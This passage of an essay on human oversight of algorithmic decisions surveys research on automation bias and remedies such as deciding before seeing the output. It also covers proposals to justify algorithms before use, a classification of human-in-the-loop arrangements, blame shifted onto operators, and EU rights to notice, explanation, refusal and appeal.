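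Professionals do not necessarily do better. In a 2024 study by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Someone with this attitude could meet the AI Act's requirements for competence and authority and still accept discriminatory recommendations.

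Training people to evaluate AI advice isn't enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received correct advice on all six cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three. Average scores were 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. No group worked without advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

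Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) varied the working conditions of 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Requiring some of them to correct each error they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency that requires a written justification for every override adds similar extra work, which could discourage staff from overriding wrong suggestions.

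These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and using a machine for longer may also erode the skill that oversight requires. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI tool that points out growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

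### Deciding before seeing the output

The best-known remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it made them rely less on wrong advice than showing them the advice with an explanation did. However, participants most disliked the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

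A 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help, found a more serious drawback. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Having reviewers decide before they see an AI's answer could increase mistakes. In an invented example, an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Reviewers who see its answer first reject 2 of the 10 wrong answers and 2 of the 90 right ones, so they make 8 + 2 = 10 errors. Reviewers who decide first reject 5 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so they make 5 + 9 = 14 errors. The second method could still be preferable if the AI's mistakes leave people without food and the reviewers' mistakes only cause small overpayments. An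 agency has to decide which errors matter most before it can judge whether the method works.

Deciding first also takes time, and it can't help a reviewer who sees the same incorrect data as the program. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination tended to do better where the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. Oversight is therefore most promising where people have knowledge that the machine lacks.

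### Justifying an algorithm before using it

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that staff can oversee it. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, Green would leave decisions to people unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. The agency would test oversight in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

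The public or an elected body then reviews the report and can reject it. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A review like this could have revealed Robodebt's use of averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet left out. Under the AI Act, public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's rights and describe how staff will oversee the systems, but they don't have to test that oversight or get public approval.

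A council vote doesn't guarantee fair treatment, since the council might approve a system that saves money for most residents but harms a few hundred disabled people. A laboratory test before adoption can't show how attentive staff will be after three years.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that designers can counter this decline. AI agents are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, and the paper describes users who approve so many requests from them that they stop reading the requests. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help overseers follow what the system is doing. They also want employers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their professional skills in practice. A benefits office could maintain caseworkers' skills by having them decide some applications each week without the program.

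Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it can fix the problem, partly because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a developer who claims that pauses or rotation will help can test them, and under Green's procedure the algorithm would stay out of use until the tests succeed.

### From monitoring to repeated interaction

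"Human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of human influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can calculate. It treats the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult as it runs. A consultation counts as a real query only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the number of real queries determines the type of arrangement.

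| Arrangement | Real queries | Route planner | Tracing responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores | Easy, but the person had little influence |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one | Fairly easy, because one choice settles the result |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | Hears that the driver wants to visit a sibling, asks a series of questions, and may suggest the train | Hard, because each answer affects what follows |

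A program's question to a caseworker is a real query only if the caseworker could give more than one answer and the program takes the answer into account. Otherwise, the caseworker is only monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues use this distinction to explain the SCHUFA case. The bank seemed to make the final choice, but if it accepted everyone above a certain score and refused everyone below it, a program could have done the same.

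They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals part of the machine's reasoning and gives the person a chance to correct it. They point out that asking 20 yes-or-no questions is much easier for a person than presenting every combination of answers at once, since there would be

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 options.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when a program asks people questions as it runs. Even with a complete log, an investigator can't simply change one answer and rerun the process, because the program might then ask different questions that nobody has answered. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it.

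Their classification is a good way to expose token oversight, but it doesn't show that more questions lead to better decisions. Beck's participants became less careful when they had more to do, and a tired bank employee could answer 20 questions as mechanically as a single question.

### The moral crumple zone

Even a person with very little influence over an automated system can end up with most of the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

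Chiodo and colleagues report that in the 2018 Uber crash, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It first warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. The driver was partly at fault, because she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that required constant attention and almost no action, a kind of work people do badly.

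Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, officers would have to reject 24 matches for every correct one.

Blaming the operator can also harm people whose cases come later, because an agency that disciplines a caseworker but keeps the same program will probably repeat the error. Sometimes the blame falls on the person who was harmed, as when Robodebt treated people as debtors because they hadn't corrected its income averaging.

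Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could hold several parties liable, as British courts did when workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. Parliament then let victims claim the full amount from any one of these employers, which could recover shares from the others. That rule would help someone too ill to sue several companies, but dividing the damages would be harder because there is no obvious equivalent of exposure time for a design fault or an overworked reviewer.

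### The rights of the person judged

Nearly all this research is about how well the overseer decides. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that it therefore protects the overseer's agency when it should protect that of the person subject to the decision. A judge or caseworker may decide well while that person still has no way to understand, question or change the decision. Ji also criticises research on recourse, meaning the steps a person can take to get a different result, such as paying off a debt to qualify for a loan. Such advice takes the goal for granted, whether or not the person had any part in choosing it.

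Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns life-changing choices such as a career, so it doesn't show how often oversight neglects people in benefit or credit decisions. But European law has the weakness Ji describes. Once a human is meaningfully involved, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person judged loses the specific rights it gives to human intervention and to contest the decision. If a caseworker honestly considers a wrong score and follows it, the applicant therefore has fewer rights under the GDPR than if no caseworker had been involved, though they may still be able to appeal under national law.

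The person being judged needs decision rights of their own. The right to refuse gives them a share in approving the decision, and the right to appeal lets them check it. Notice and explanation make it possible to use either right.

| Right | What EU law provides | When it may be of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Organisations must disclose solely automated decisions, and the AI Act requires notice when a listed high-risk system helps to decide | The notice is buried in a long privacy policy |
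| Explanation | The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the AI Act covers many decisions that a human makes with a high-risk system | The person learns the factors but not which one counted against them |
| Refusal | A person can withhold consent, but not if a contract or a law justifies the automated decision | The alternative is to go without a loan or benefit |
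| Appeal | Article 22 lets people contest solely automated decisions | The person is too ill to appeal, or the harm is already done |

A notice about automated decisions has to describe what happens in practice. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". After the SCHUFA ruling, this description could mislead someone who sees a bank employee's name on a refusal into thinking that Article 22 doesn't apply. A better notice would tell people that a score was used, who calculated it and how often the bank departs from it.

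The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. The court ruled that the agency owed her an understandable account of how it had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that the explanation could show how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could be enough for someone wrongly refused because of an old address to identify the mistake. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

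The right to refuse is weakest for benefit claimants, who cannot get the benefit elsewhere. A real right of refusal would let a claimant choose a human assessment without losing the benefit or waiting months longer. Some people would still choose the machine, perhaps because a caseworker had treated them badly.

Appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, but an agency could reduce that burden by continuing payments until it has heard the appeal. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and allows EU countries to let such organisations act without that authorisation. Only the second option helps someone who doesn't know a score exists.
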